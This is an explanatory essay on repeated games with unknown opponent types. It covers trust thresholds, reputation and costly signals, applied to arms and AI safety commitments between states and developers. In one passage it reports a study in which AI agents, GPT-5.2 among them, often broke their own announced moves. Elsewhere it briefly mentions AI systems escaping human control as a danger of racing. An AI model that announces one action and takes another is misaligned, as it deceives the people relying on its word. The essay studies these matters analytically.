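# Negotiating safety commitments repeatedly with a party whose intentions are unknown

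## What does it mean to negotiate with a party of unknown type?

Governments that want to limit a dangerous technology often have to rely on promises that no court can enforce. For example, states promise each other to cap a class of weapon, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) promise governments to test a system before releasing it. The same parties usually meet again some months later, and each must then decide whether to keep honoring its promise without knowing if the other ever meant to honor its own. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, model such dealings as a repeated game with incomplete information, in which the parties face the same choice many times and each knows its own aims but can only estimate the other's.

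*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic scenarios for testing AI systems, includes one in which the defence minister of a mid-sized state negotiates with the state's main rival over drones that can find and kill people without a human confirming the strike. If both states sign a verifiable limit and enforce it, they keep rough military parity and are less likely to escalate by accident. If the minister's state presses ahead while the rival holds back, it gains a decisive advantage in the air, which is the minister's best outcome. If both press ahead, they enter an expensive and dangerous arms race. The rival faces the same choice, and the minister cannot observe its internal deliberations.

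A promise to hold back in this way is a safety commitment. A round is a period after which each side can look at what the other did and choose again, such as the six months between two inspections or the interval between two releases of an AI model. A side cooperates in a round if it keeps the commitment and defects if it breaks it. A party's type is what it wants and how it is disposed to act, which the party knows and the other side doesn't. Most of the theory needs only three types. A conditional cooperator prefers to keep the agreement as long as the other side keeps it. An opportunist would gain from a breach and keeps the agreement only while doing so is to its advantage. An exploiter defects whatever the other side does. Exploiters reveal themselves quickly, but opportunists may keep a promise for years, sometimes to build a reputation, and during that time their record looks just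 like a conditional cooperator's.

### Two opportunists who know each other

Suppose first that both states are opportunists and both know it, so neither is uncertain about the other's type. The numbers below show how much each state values each outcome, with the minister's state first.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| State cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| State defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

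This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the rival cooperates, the state gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the rival defects, the state gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So in a single round both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

Repetition changes this if the parties care enough about the future. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party puts on the next round relative to the present one. With δ at 0.9, a payoff of 3 next round is worth 2.7 now, and a payoff of 3 in every round forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), or 30. δ can also account for the risk that dealings break off, because a constant chance of the game ending after each round has much the same effect as discounting (Rasmusen 2005, *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*).

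Now suppose both sides follow a rule of permanent retaliation, cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. Keeping the promise is worth 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it yields 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both values by (1 − δ) shows that keeping the promise is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so each opportunist keeps its word whenever δ is at least 0.5. Rasmusen finds the same threshold in a similar example with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0, and concludes that only very impatient players would be much tempted to cheat.

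Tit-for-tat is a rule under which a party cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. It is gentler, so it deters less. An opportunist can cheat in one round and take its punishment in the next, for payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which beats steady cooperation if δ is below 2/3. If δ is above 2/3, the injured party does better to overlook a breach, because retaliating would lock both sides into the same alternation, and a clever opponent can work this out. This is roughly why Rasmusen finds that tit-for-tat is almost never a fully credible threat between perfectly rational players. Both rules also require a party to be able to tell cooperation from defection, which Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, counts among the conditions for reciprocity.

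Cooperation can last once the threshold of 0.5 is met, but it isn't guaranteed. According to the Folk Theorem, sufficiently patient players can settle into almost any pattern of conduct, including permanent mutual defection. If everyone knows which round is the last, cooperation breaks down altogether, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

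The unravelling argument bears on AI because some people think the competition has an end point. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe, but doubt, the view that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain) will be able to dominate everyone else. If two governments both believed this and thought they could tell when AGI was close, threats of later retaliation would do little to deter either of them.

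### One trial with a stranger

Suppose next that the minister doesn't know the rival's type. With probability p it is a conditional cooperator, which will cooperate from the first round and go on as long as the minister's state does. Otherwise it is an exploiter. The minister can defect from the outset, or can try cooperation once, continuing if the rival reciprocates and defecting for ever if it doesn't. With δ at 0.9 the totals over all rounds are:

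| | Rival is a conditional cooperator | Rival is an exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Try cooperation once | 30 | 9 |
| Defect from the start | 14 | 10 |

Trying cooperation gains 16 if the rival is a conditional cooperator and loses 1 if it is an exploiter. If p is the probability that the rival is a conditional cooperator, the trial is worthwhile when 16p is at least 1 − p, which means p must be at least 1/17, or about 5.9 per cent. A minister who thinks there is a 94 per cent chance of facing an exploiter should therefore still try cooperating.

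That advice depends almost entirely on the 0 in the corner of the matrix. Suppose that a betrayal gives the state −20 instead of 0, because the rival uses its head start to do lasting damage. The trial against an exploiter now totals −11 instead of 9, the loss grows from 1 to 21, and the condition becomes 16p ≥ 21(1 − p). The minimum p rises to 21/37, about 57 per cent, even though the rival and the value of a working agreement are unchanged. Much of the familiar advice to open generously and see what happens comes from games in which the first betrayal does little harm, but safety commitments tend to concern things for which it does serious harm.

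Greater patience lowers the required probability of a conditional cooperator again. If δ is 0.99 and a betrayal still reduces the state's payoff by 20, a 10 per cent chance is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. If δ is 0.8, the chance must be 78 per cent. These figures also assume that the betrayed state recovers and keeps receiving its 1 per round. If the betrayal ended that income too, the required probability at δ = 0.9 would be about 65 per cent.

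The political scientist Robert Jervis reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he argued that the loss a state suffers from cooperating alone does more than any other payoff to drive states into conflict. A hunter who will starve if he misses one meal can't risk trusting his companions, however much he likes them. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions, while Austria, with strong neighbours on every side, would have been in grave danger by the time the intentions were clear. Jervis also cites the debate over a crash programme to build the American hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, and supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. The two camps could have agreed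 completely about Soviet intentions and still recommended opposite policies.

### When both sides would rather cooperate

In the prisoner's dilemma each side would like to cheat if it could get away with it. Sometimes neither would. Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any one of them can desert and catch a less valuable hare alone. Everyone's first choice is the stag, and a hunter deserts only if he expects the others to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game, and it describes two conditional cooperators. Swapping two numbers in the earlier matrix produces it:

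| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| State cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| State defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival will cooperate. In a single round, the state's expected payoff is 5p if it cooperates and 3p + (1 − p) if it defects, so p must be at least 1/3 for cooperation to be worthwhile. If the payoff from being betrayed falls from 0 to −20, p must be at least 21/23, or about 91 per cent. Two conditional cooperators who are each 85 per cent confident that the other will cooperate will then both defect.

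*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a general threshold for cooperating with a party that may be an exploiter. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, defecting alone pays g, and cooperating alone loses l. A party should cooperate only if it puts the chance that the other is an exploiter at no more than (1 − g)/(1 − g + l). Above that threshold, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its own. Below it, cooperation is possible, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium because a party that expects the other to defect will defect too. The paper also finds that moving in turn can remove this self-fulfilling fear when mistrust is low, provided the second party rarely misreads the first one's move.

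The table gives the minimum belief for both games, with the repeated versions at a discount factor of 0.9.

| | Betrayal yields 0 | Betrayal costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, one round | no belief is enough | no belief is enough |
| Prisoner's dilemma, repeated | 1/17 (6%) | 21/37 (57%) |
| Assurance game, one round | 1/3 (33%) | 21/23 (91%) |
| Assurance game, repeated | 1/39 (3%) | 21/59 (36%) |

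When a state would lose 20 from being betrayed, it needs less trust to try cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma than in a single assurance game. In this example, the prospect of many future rounds encourages cooperation more than a shared preference for it does.

Conditional cooperators often fear each other because of what each does to feel safe. Jervis defines the security dilemma as the problem that many of the ways a state increases its own security make other states less secure. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but any navy large enough to do that also threatened every country with a coast. Officials may not even notice the cooperative option. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built, only Russia built, or both did, and favoured building the railway.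 Jervis observes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

Researchers disagree about which of the two games fits AI development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then argue that it leaves out the dangers of the race itself, including preventive war and AI systems that escape human control. On their account, racing may make sense only against an opponent who is certain to race, which is close to an assurance game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs under which two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones in any single round. Only the risk that builds up over the whole race can reverse this. Two safe developers expect 59 each, while two unsafe ones expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so mutual safety is better once the chance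 of disaster passes about 13 per cent. A government that puts that chance at 2 per cent and one that puts it at 30 per cent are therefore playing different games, and neither can be sure what the other believes.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the problem. That objection seems fair if the numbers are taken literally, because real agreements allow partial compliance, and a party can often notice a breach and respond before the damage is complete. The thresholds are more useful for seeing which way the answer moves, and how fast, when one payoff changes.

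### Trusting an exploiter, punishing a conditional cooperator

The state should update its belief p as evidence comes in. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds on the rival's type (the posterior) are the old odds (the prior) multiplied by how much likelier the observed conduct is from one type than from the other. Suppose the state starts out 80 per cent confident that its rival is a conditional cooperator, which is odds of 4 to 1. Its monitoring catches every breach but also wrongly reports one in a tenth of the rounds in which the rival keeps its word. A report of a breach is then ten times likelier if the rival is an exploiter, so a single report changes the odds to 4 to 10. Confidence falls to 29 per cent, below the 1/3 needed to cooperate in the one-round assurance game. The calculation assumes that the rival's type is fixed, but Jervis warns that it may not be, since leaders cannot bind their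 successors.

A state that acts on such estimates can make two mistakes. It can trust an exploiter, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma above it then loses 1 or 21, depending on the stakes. Or it can punish a conditional cooperator and forgo 16. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis built a model of how conflicts start around each mistake, and MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares the two. In the deterrence model, one side makes concessions to win better behaviour, but the other takes them as a sign of weakness and demands more, and war may follow if it ignores a sincere final warning. The remedy is firmness. In the spiral model, one side punishes to win better behaviour, but the other becomes frightened or angry and hardens, and the first concludes that it punished too lightly. The remedy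 here is conciliation, so applying either model's remedy in the other's situation makes the conflict worse.

Jervis gives an example of each. In the 1930s the British treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War. In 1949 a senator asked US Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether a country with no plans for aggression had any cause to fear the new NATO treaty. Acheson said it had none, and that any nation which claimed to be the target should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. By Bayes' rule, a Soviet protest was evidence of aggressive aims only to the extent that a peaceful but frightened Soviet Union would have been less likely to protest than an aggressive one. Acheson seems to have assumed that a peaceful one would have kept quiet.

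The MIT OpenCourseWare handout suggests that threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because it will read any concession as weakness. Conciliation may be safer with an aggressor that sincerely thinks of itself as a victim. Concessions are riskier when the other side is strong, or when its gains would help it take more. It is less clear how often each mistake occurs. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite the theorist Andrew Kydd's view that spirals between parties who want only security are probably a small share of conflicts. They reply that such spirals can be quite likely in a repeated game, even when the parties seldom misread each other.

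People who argue about threats and conciliation in general are often arguing about one particular opponent. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, thought the two schools in the Cold War debate differed in their reading of Soviet intentions and hardly at all in their general theory of international relations. If the choice of policy depends on whether the chance of a conditional cooperator exceeds 57 per cent, an adviser who puts it at 70 per cent and a colleague who puts it at 40 per cent will disagree even if both calculate perfectly. More evidence may not settle the disagreement soon. Jervis found that decision-makers tend to fit new information into their existing beliefs, and he denied that this is always irrational, because the evidence is so ambiguous and the other side so often tries to deceive. If the rival answers sanctions with hostility, one adviser attributes it to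 fear and the other to ambition, and both can become more confident in their original view.

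## Why would an untrustworthy party keep its promises for a while?

Suppose the two states in the drone negotiation sign an agreement that lasts exactly ten rounds. The payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the other if only one defects), and for simplicity neither state discounts the future. If both are opportunists and both know it, both will defect in round ten, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to round one. Each state ends up with 10 in total, when it could have had 30 if both had cooperated in every round.

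In the many experiments run by the early 1980s, people commonly cooperated for some time and earned more than they could have by reasoning backwards from the end. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) found that selfish and fully rational players would do the same, provided that one of them had a small doubt about the other.

### A small chance of tit-for-tat

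The state doesn't know whether its rival always plays tit-for-tat or is an opportunist. It assigns probability p to tit-for-tat. The logic is easiest to follow when p is high, say 70 per cent.

A tit-for-tat player never defects just after the state has cooperated, so if the rival does this, the state knows that it faces an opportunist. The unravelling argument then applies to all the remaining rounds, and both sides get 1 in each. An opportunist that cheats in round one gets 5 and then nine payoffs of 1, for a total of 14. If it imitates tit-for-tat instead, the state keeps cooperating and the opportunist gets 3 in each of the first eight rounds. It cheats in round nine for 5, and both sides defect in round ten for 1, which brings its total to 30. It doesn't wait until round ten to cheat, because by then the state has no future cooperation to protect and will defect too.

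The state knows all this but still cooperates through round nine. It faces a 30 per cent chance of betrayal in that round, but the plan is worth 29.9 on average. Its best alternative, worth 29.8, is to cheat in round eight, make amends in round nine and cheat again in round ten. If p were below two-thirds, that alternative would be better, and the last rounds would become a complicated contest over who cheats first.

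Kreps and colleagues prove that this contest can last only a limited number of rounds, however long the whole game is, though they don't solve the contest itself. The state can always cooperate until the rival first betrays it, then defect in every later round. Against a tit-for-tat player, the state then gets the full value of cooperation in every remaining round. Against an opportunist, it loses at most the damage from one betrayal. The value of this strategy therefore grows with the number of rounds left. An opportunist that imitates tit-for-tat gets a total within about one betrayal of the state's, so its payoff from imitating grows too. The gain from cheating stays the same, so with enough rounds left, an opportunist does better to wait.

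For the payoffs used here, Kreps and colleagues' formula implies that neither side defects while more than 3 + 6/p rounds remain, as long as the players don't settle on a pattern that is worse for both than another one open to them. If p is 10 per cent, defection may occur only in the last 63 rounds, and if p is 1 per cent, only in the last 603. With two rounds a year, even 63 rounds take more than 31 years, so for either value of p the formula doesn't rule out defection at any point in an agreement that will lapse in ten years. But these limits are very loose. In one of the paper's examples, the state is almost certain that it faces tit-for-tat, and the formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although Kreps and colleagues expect it only in the last round.

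An opportunistic rival will imitate tit-for-tat even if the state knows it is an opportunist, as long as the rival isn't sure that the state knows. The rival hopes to deceive the state, and the state acts as if deceived because it also gains from the cooperation. Kreps and colleagues show that the same thing happens with further layers of uncertainty, for example when the rival knows that the state isn't fooled, but the state is unsure whether the rival knows this. Two governments could keep an agreement for years while each privately considered the other an opportunist.

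The argument is weaker when the conditional cooperator prefers mutual cooperation but isn't tied to a rule like tit-for-tat. If only one side might have that preference and everyone knows the other is an opportunist, both defect from the start. If each side thinks the other might have it, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but they can also defect throughout, as in the assurance game.

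### What a kept promise reveals

In the ten-round example, the rival keeps its promise eight times, and the state still puts the chance that the rival is a tit-for-tat player at 70 per cent, as it did at the start. Both types would have kept the promise in those rounds, so by Bayes' rule the state learns nothing from seeing it kept.

An opportunist will usually imitate a conditional cooperator imperfectly. Suppose the state starts with a probability of 0.2 that its rival is a conditional cooperator, which always keeps its promise, and that an opportunist keeps its promise in any one round with probability m. After one kept promise, the state's new probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8m), which is 0.24 if m is 0.8 and 0.56 if m is 0.2. If m is 0.8, the state needs to see seven kept promises in a row before it thinks its rival is more likely than not a conditional cooperator, and seventeen before it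 is 90 per cent sure. If m is 0.2, it needs one kept promise to reach the first threshold and three to reach the second.

A long record of good conduct is weak evidence of trustworthiness if an opportunist would have behaved well in the same circumstances. The most revealing actions are those that an opportunist would lose too much by copying. In the 1982 model, opportunists always imitate trustworthy parties early on and stop near the end, so the state gets its best evidence about the rival around the time it has the least left to gain from that evidence.

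Imitation still has some value to the state. If the rival in the ten-round example turns out to be an opportunist, the state gets 25, compared with 10 from ten rounds of mutual defection. But this again depends on how much harm a betrayal does. If the betrayal in round nine gives the state −20 instead of 0, its total falls to 5, which is worse than mutual defection from the start.

### A reputation for retaliating

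An opportunist may also imitate a party that punishes. The standard example is the economist Reinhard Selten's chain-store game. A chain has a monopoly in each of ten towns, and one competitor per town decides, in turn, whether to open a shop. If the competitor stays out, it gets 0 and the chain gets 2. If it enters and the chain tolerates it, the competitor gets 0.5 and the chain gets 0. If the chain starts a price war, the competitor gets −0.5 and the chain gets −1. In the last town the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it will tolerate entry. A price war in the ninth town therefore can't deter the last competitor, so the chain will tolerate entry there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town.

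In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the chain is tough, meaning that it prefers a price war to giving way. In their solution, a competitor with n towns still to go (including its own) stays out if it thinks the chance of a tough chain is above 0.5ⁿ. If the chance is 10 per cent, the first seven competitors stay out because they know that even an ordinary chain would fight to protect its reputation, and the chain collects 14 without fighting anyone. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explored the same idea in a companion article with more commercial detail.

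The eighth competitor enters. An ordinary chain then fights with probability one-third. If it fights, the competitors' estimate of the chance that it is tough rises from 10 to 25 per cent, and the ninth is indifferent between entering and staying out. If it gives way, both remaining competitors enter. Even if the chance that the chain is tough is only one in a thousand, competitors stay out as long as more than ten towns remain. But an ordinary chain that cares too little about the future, which with these payoffs means a discount factor below one-third, gives way to the first competitor that enters.

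A government that wants to deter breaches of a safety agreement may be in the chain's position. Punishing a breach can leave it worse off than letting the breach pass, but it may punish anyway because others are watching. Observers learn only a moderate amount from this, just as the competitors' estimate rose only to 25 per cent. Kreps and Wilson find that if the other side might also be tough, the two play a game of chicken. In each round a weak party gives in with a small probability and otherwise holds out, so both can suffer losses for some time. The same can happen in bargaining when each side tries to look as if it never lowers its terms.

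### How long must a party act the part?

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine later found a result that holds with or without a known last round. It concerns a patient party facing a series of opponents, each of which plays once, cares only about that round and knows the whole record. The opponents assign some probability, μ, to the possibility that the party is committed to taking the same action in every round, such as keeping its promise. Schmidt (1992), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, restates their central point that a party that always takes this action can surprise its opponents only a limited number of times.

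Suppose the opponents cooperate only if they think the party will keep its promise with probability at least t. Each time they think the probability is below t and the party keeps its promise anyway, their estimate of the probability that the party is committed rises by a factor of more than 1/t. This estimate starts at μ and cannot exceed 1, so the number of such rounds is at most ln μ/ln t. If μ is 1 per cent and t is 50 per cent, each such round at least doubles the estimate. Six doublings bring it to 64 per cent and a seventh would take it past 100, so there can be at most six such rounds.

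The table gives the maximum number of rounds for two values of μ. The thresholds of 33 and 91 per cent come from the earlier one-round assurance game, with betrayal payoffs of 0 and −20.

| | Opponents need 33% | Opponents need 50% | Opponents need 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial chance of commitment 1% | 4 | 6 | 50 |
| Initial chance of commitment 20% | 1 | 2 | 17 |

In the worst case, the party keeps its promise for fifty rounds while its opponents break theirs, and it loses 20 in each round. With a discount factor of 0.99, its guaranteed average payoff is then −4.9 per round, which is worse than the 1 per round it gets if everyone defects throughout. With a discount factor of 0.999, the guarantee rises to 3.8, out of a possible 5. An opportunist with a dangerous technology must therefore be very patient for this result to give it a reason to act honestly, although in practice its opponents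 might start keeping their promises much sooner.

The opponents also only need to expect that the party will keep its promise next time, even if they aren't convinced that it is committed. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) gives the example of a firm that can put high or low effort into a product. The firm gets 2 in a round when it makes a high effort and customers buy the expensive version, and 1 when it makes a low effort and they buy the cheap one. If customers think there is any chance that the firm always makes a high effort, then in any equilibrium without randomisation it gets an average of at least 2δ per round, where δ is its discount factor (1.8 if δ is 0.9), because it loses at most one round to customers who doubt it. An opportunistic firm may keep making a high effort for ever without customers finding out that it is opportunistic, and they have no reason to complain. If they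 can observe its effort only imperfectly, the firm will eventually start to cheat a little and its reputation will decline.

### When both sides are patient

Unlike a customer who buys once, a government that negotiates over safety for decades may refuse to cooperate even when it fully expects the other side to keep its word, because it worries about what will happen afterwards. Schmidt constructs a game in which both sides gain by cooperating, and the first side gets 10 in each round when they do. The second side thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the first is an ordinary party, a 10 per cent chance that it is committed to cooperating, and a 10 per cent chance that it doesn't care what happens. The first side cooperates in every round, but the second refuses to in every twentieth round, so the first gets an average of 9.5.

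The second side would gain by cooperating in that twentieth round, but it doesn't dare change the routine, because a party that doesn't care what happens might respond by defecting forever. Since it never changes the routine, it never finds out that an ordinary party would have been pleased. The loss in this example is small, but Schmidt gets the average down to 5 by also allowing threats that the first side would not want to carry out.

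Schmidt then finds that Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee extends to two parties that both care about the future only if one is sufficiently more patient than the other and their interests conflict. Their interests conflict, in his sense, when the conduct for which the patient party would most like to be known leaves the other side with the lowest payoff that anyone could force on it. Nothing worse can then happen to the other side if it goes along. If both sides would like to be known for conduct of this kind, they can't both succeed, and the advantage goes to the one that is much more patient or that seemed more likely to be committed at the start.

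The chain-store game meets Schmidt's condition, because the chain wants to be known for fighting and fighting holds competitors to a payoff of 0. The prisoner's dilemma also meets it, but the result is useless there, because a party that could commit to a single action would choose to defect, which guarantees it only the 1 per round it could have had anyway. Schmidt points out that the difficulty in the prisoner's dilemma is committing to cooperate. Between two patient parties, then, the theory supports a reputation for retaliating better than one for keeping promises.

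This is part of a wider problem with the 1982 models. Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that a theorist can get almost any pattern of behavior from patient players by choosing which unusual type they worry about. If that type plays tit-for-tat, the players cooperate, but other types can lead to different behavior. Schmidt replies that real players would have many types in mind at once, and that his guarantee holds whatever the other types are. This answers the objection well for the chain-store game but does little to answer it for the prisoner's dilemma.

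Mistakes can strengthen a reputation between patient parties. In *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*, Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues studied a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other side gets −1. Each side's intended move goes wrong with some small probability. These accidents occasionally trigger every reward and punishment in the more patient party's strategy, so the other side learns how that party responds. In Schmidt's example, the other side never learned this. If the probability of an accident is 5 per cent and both parties are patient, the more patient one gets close to 1.4 per round.

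The patient party can get a payoff of 1.4, more than it would get from honest cooperation, by alternating between cooperating and defecting while the other side always cooperates. The best reputation for it in this model is therefore for keeping half of its promises and punishing anyone who objects. Celentani and colleagues assume there is some chance that the patient party follows any given rule with a limited memory, and they note that the rarer the accidents are, the more patient the party has to be.

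### Tests in the laboratory

If reputation were the only reason to cooperate, people who play several rounds with the same partner should cooperate at first and defect towards the end, and people who meet a new partner each time should always defect. Andreoni and Miller tested this in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993). Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) describe four versions of the experiment, each with 200 choices. Participants played 20 ten-round games in the first version and 200 one-round games in the second. The other two versions used ten-round games but changed the chance of meeting a pre-programmed opponent, which might change how much participants valued a reputation.

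Andreoni and Miller found that the reputation model predicted cooperation well. They also found steady cooperation among people who played only one-round games and so had no reputation to protect. This cooperation had not declined even after 200 games. They concluded that a significant number of people are altruistic and that the reputations in the longer games were well deserved. This supports the assumption that opportunists have somebody to imitate. It also means that an observer who treated all early cooperation as imitation would be too suspicious.

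*Revealed Reputations in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* by Cox, Jones, Pflum and Healy (2015) is harder to reconcile with the 1982 model. In that model, an opportunist cooperates because its partner can't tell what it is, and once the partner knows, both should defect. A record that exposes opportunists should therefore reduce cooperation with them. But when players in the experiment saw how their partners had behaved in the past, cooperation rose overall. This is encouraging for an agreement between governments, since it suggests that better information about past conduct need not destroy the cooperation that rests on uncertainty.

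Experimenters have also disagreed about whether cooperation unravels as people learn. Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported in 1986 that players began defecting earlier as they gained experience, as they would if they were gradually learning to reason backwards, but Andreoni and Miller's players began defecting later. Embrey and colleagues re-examined data from earlier studies, confirmed that the results appeared to conflict, and ran a new experiment. They found that players tend to settle on a rule of cooperating until a certain round and defecting after it, and that unravelling occurs, but very slowly.

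The theory correctly predicts the general pattern of early cooperation and late defection, but its explanation is at best incomplete. Some people cooperate because they want to. Others probably keep cooperating because they haven't worked out how soon they ought to stop, which the theory rules out by assuming perfect reasoning. A government would be unwise to use the model to calculate the round in which a rival will defect, or to count on the slow unravelling of cooperation seen in experiments. A state or a company can employ people to look ahead to the last round, and may start from their conclusions instead of learning them over dozens of games.

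## Which actions reveal intentions?

The simplest way for a rival to seek trust is to promise to behave. Any type of rival can make this promise without giving anything up. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. In both earlier games, a party does better if the other side cooperates, whatever it plans to do itself, so conditional cooperators and opportunists both want the state to believe them.

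Talk may fail even between parties who are sure of each other's good intentions. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two governments that don't know exactly how much current weapons favour the attacker. If attackers have the advantage, the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, and otherwise they are in a stag hunt. Each has slightly inaccurate evidence about which game they are in, and in the simplest version each must be more than 50 per cent sure that the other will cooperate before it will cooperate itself. A government whose evidence points to a prisoner's dilemma defects. A government whose evidence only just points to a stag hunt sees an even chance that the other's evidence is less favourable, so it defects too. The same reasoning then applies to a government with slightly more favourable evidence, and so on, so governments defect however strongly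 their evidence points to a stag hunt.

Acharya and Ramsay find that letting one side speak first, with a finite set of possible messages, never changes this result. Under some conditions, letting both sides speak doesn't change it either. But they have no general result about talk. Baliga and Sjöström found in 2004 that talk can make cooperation more likely when each side is unsure how costly the other finds it to arm.

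People give some weight to words. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) found that 54 per cent of American respondents believed a country's threat of war even though the threat had cost it nothing. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that planned a move in private, announced a move and then chose one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went against its announced move 97 per cent of the time in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but 15 per cent of the time in a game that rewarded everyone according to the lowest effort in the group. The results for AI agents are not evidence about how states or firms behave.

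### A first step of the right size

A party can signal that it is trustworthy by taking a risk that an untrustworthy party would avoid. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, concluded that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. His model, which he developed further in a 2005 book, has two rounds. Both sides first decide simultaneously whether to cooperate on a preliminary step. Each sees what the other did, updates its belief about whether the other is trustworthy, and then decides whether to keep the main commitment. In the drone negotiation, the preliminary step might be a pause in production and the main commitment the limit itself.

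Suppose each side is either a conditional cooperator or an opportunist. A conditional cooperator has the payoffs of the assurance game, 5 from mutual cooperation and 3 from betraying a cooperator, while an opportunist gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 5 from betrayal. Mutual defection again pays 1, and a betrayed party gets 0. Each side thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is a conditional cooperator, which is less than the one-third needed to risk the main commitment immediately. A preliminary step has the same payoffs multiplied by α, so if α is 0.5, the step matters half as much as the main commitment.

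Suppose that only conditional cooperators take the step, and that two parties who both take it trust each other afterwards. If the other side is a conditional cooperator, taking the step raises a party's second-round payoff from 1 to 5, whether the party then keeps the agreement or betrays it. With a 20 per cent chance of meeting a conditional cooperator, the expected gain is 0.8 for either type.

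Cooperating in the first round has a smaller expected loss for a conditional cooperator than for an opportunist. Both types lose 1 by cooperating if the other side defects, which has a probability of 80 per cent. If the other side cooperates, a conditional cooperator gains 2 by cooperating too, while an opportunist gives up 2 by doing so. These payoffs are multiplied by α, so the expected loss is 0.4α for a conditional cooperator and 1.2α for an opportunist.

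| Possible first step | α | Cost to a conditional cooperator | Cost to an opportunist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange observers at one exercise | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.24 | Opportunists copy it |
| Halt production for six months | 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Only conditional cooperators take it |
| Scrap all existing drones | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Nobody takes it |

The step separates the two types if it lowers an opportunist's payoff by at least 0.8 and a conditional cooperator's by at most 0.8, which requires α to be between 2/3 and 2. If t is the initial chance that the other side is a conditional cooperator, the range is 4t/(1 + t) to 4t/(1 − 3t).

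If the step is too small, some opportunists will copy it, but not all, because if they all did, the step would prove nothing and nobody would trust them afterwards. With α at 0.2, half of them copy it. Seeing the step then raises the state's belief that the other side is a conditional cooperator from 20 per cent to exactly one-third, and conditional cooperators make the main commitment only some of the time. If the step is too large, two conditional cooperators will refuse it and never learn that the other is one too.

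Kydd's most optimistic claim is that some step of the right size exists however little the parties trust each other. The formula supports this, but the range of suitable sizes (α) narrows as trust (t) falls. If t is 5 per cent, α must be between 0.19 and 0.24. If t is one-third or more, a conditional cooperator will take a step of any size, but if the step is small, every opportunist may take it too.

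The range also narrows if betrayal does serious harm. If betrayal yields −20 instead of 0 and t is again 20 per cent, the expected loss from taking the step is 16.4α for a conditional cooperator and 17.2α for an opportunist. Almost all of this loss comes from the risk of betrayal, which is the same for both types. To separate them, the step must be worth between 4.7 and 4.9 per cent of the main commitment, and it is hard to imagine two governments judging its value that precisely. Kydd also sets aside the possibility that both sides defect throughout because each expects the other to, arguing that parties who trust each other enough would not settle for this.

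### Testing Kydd's model

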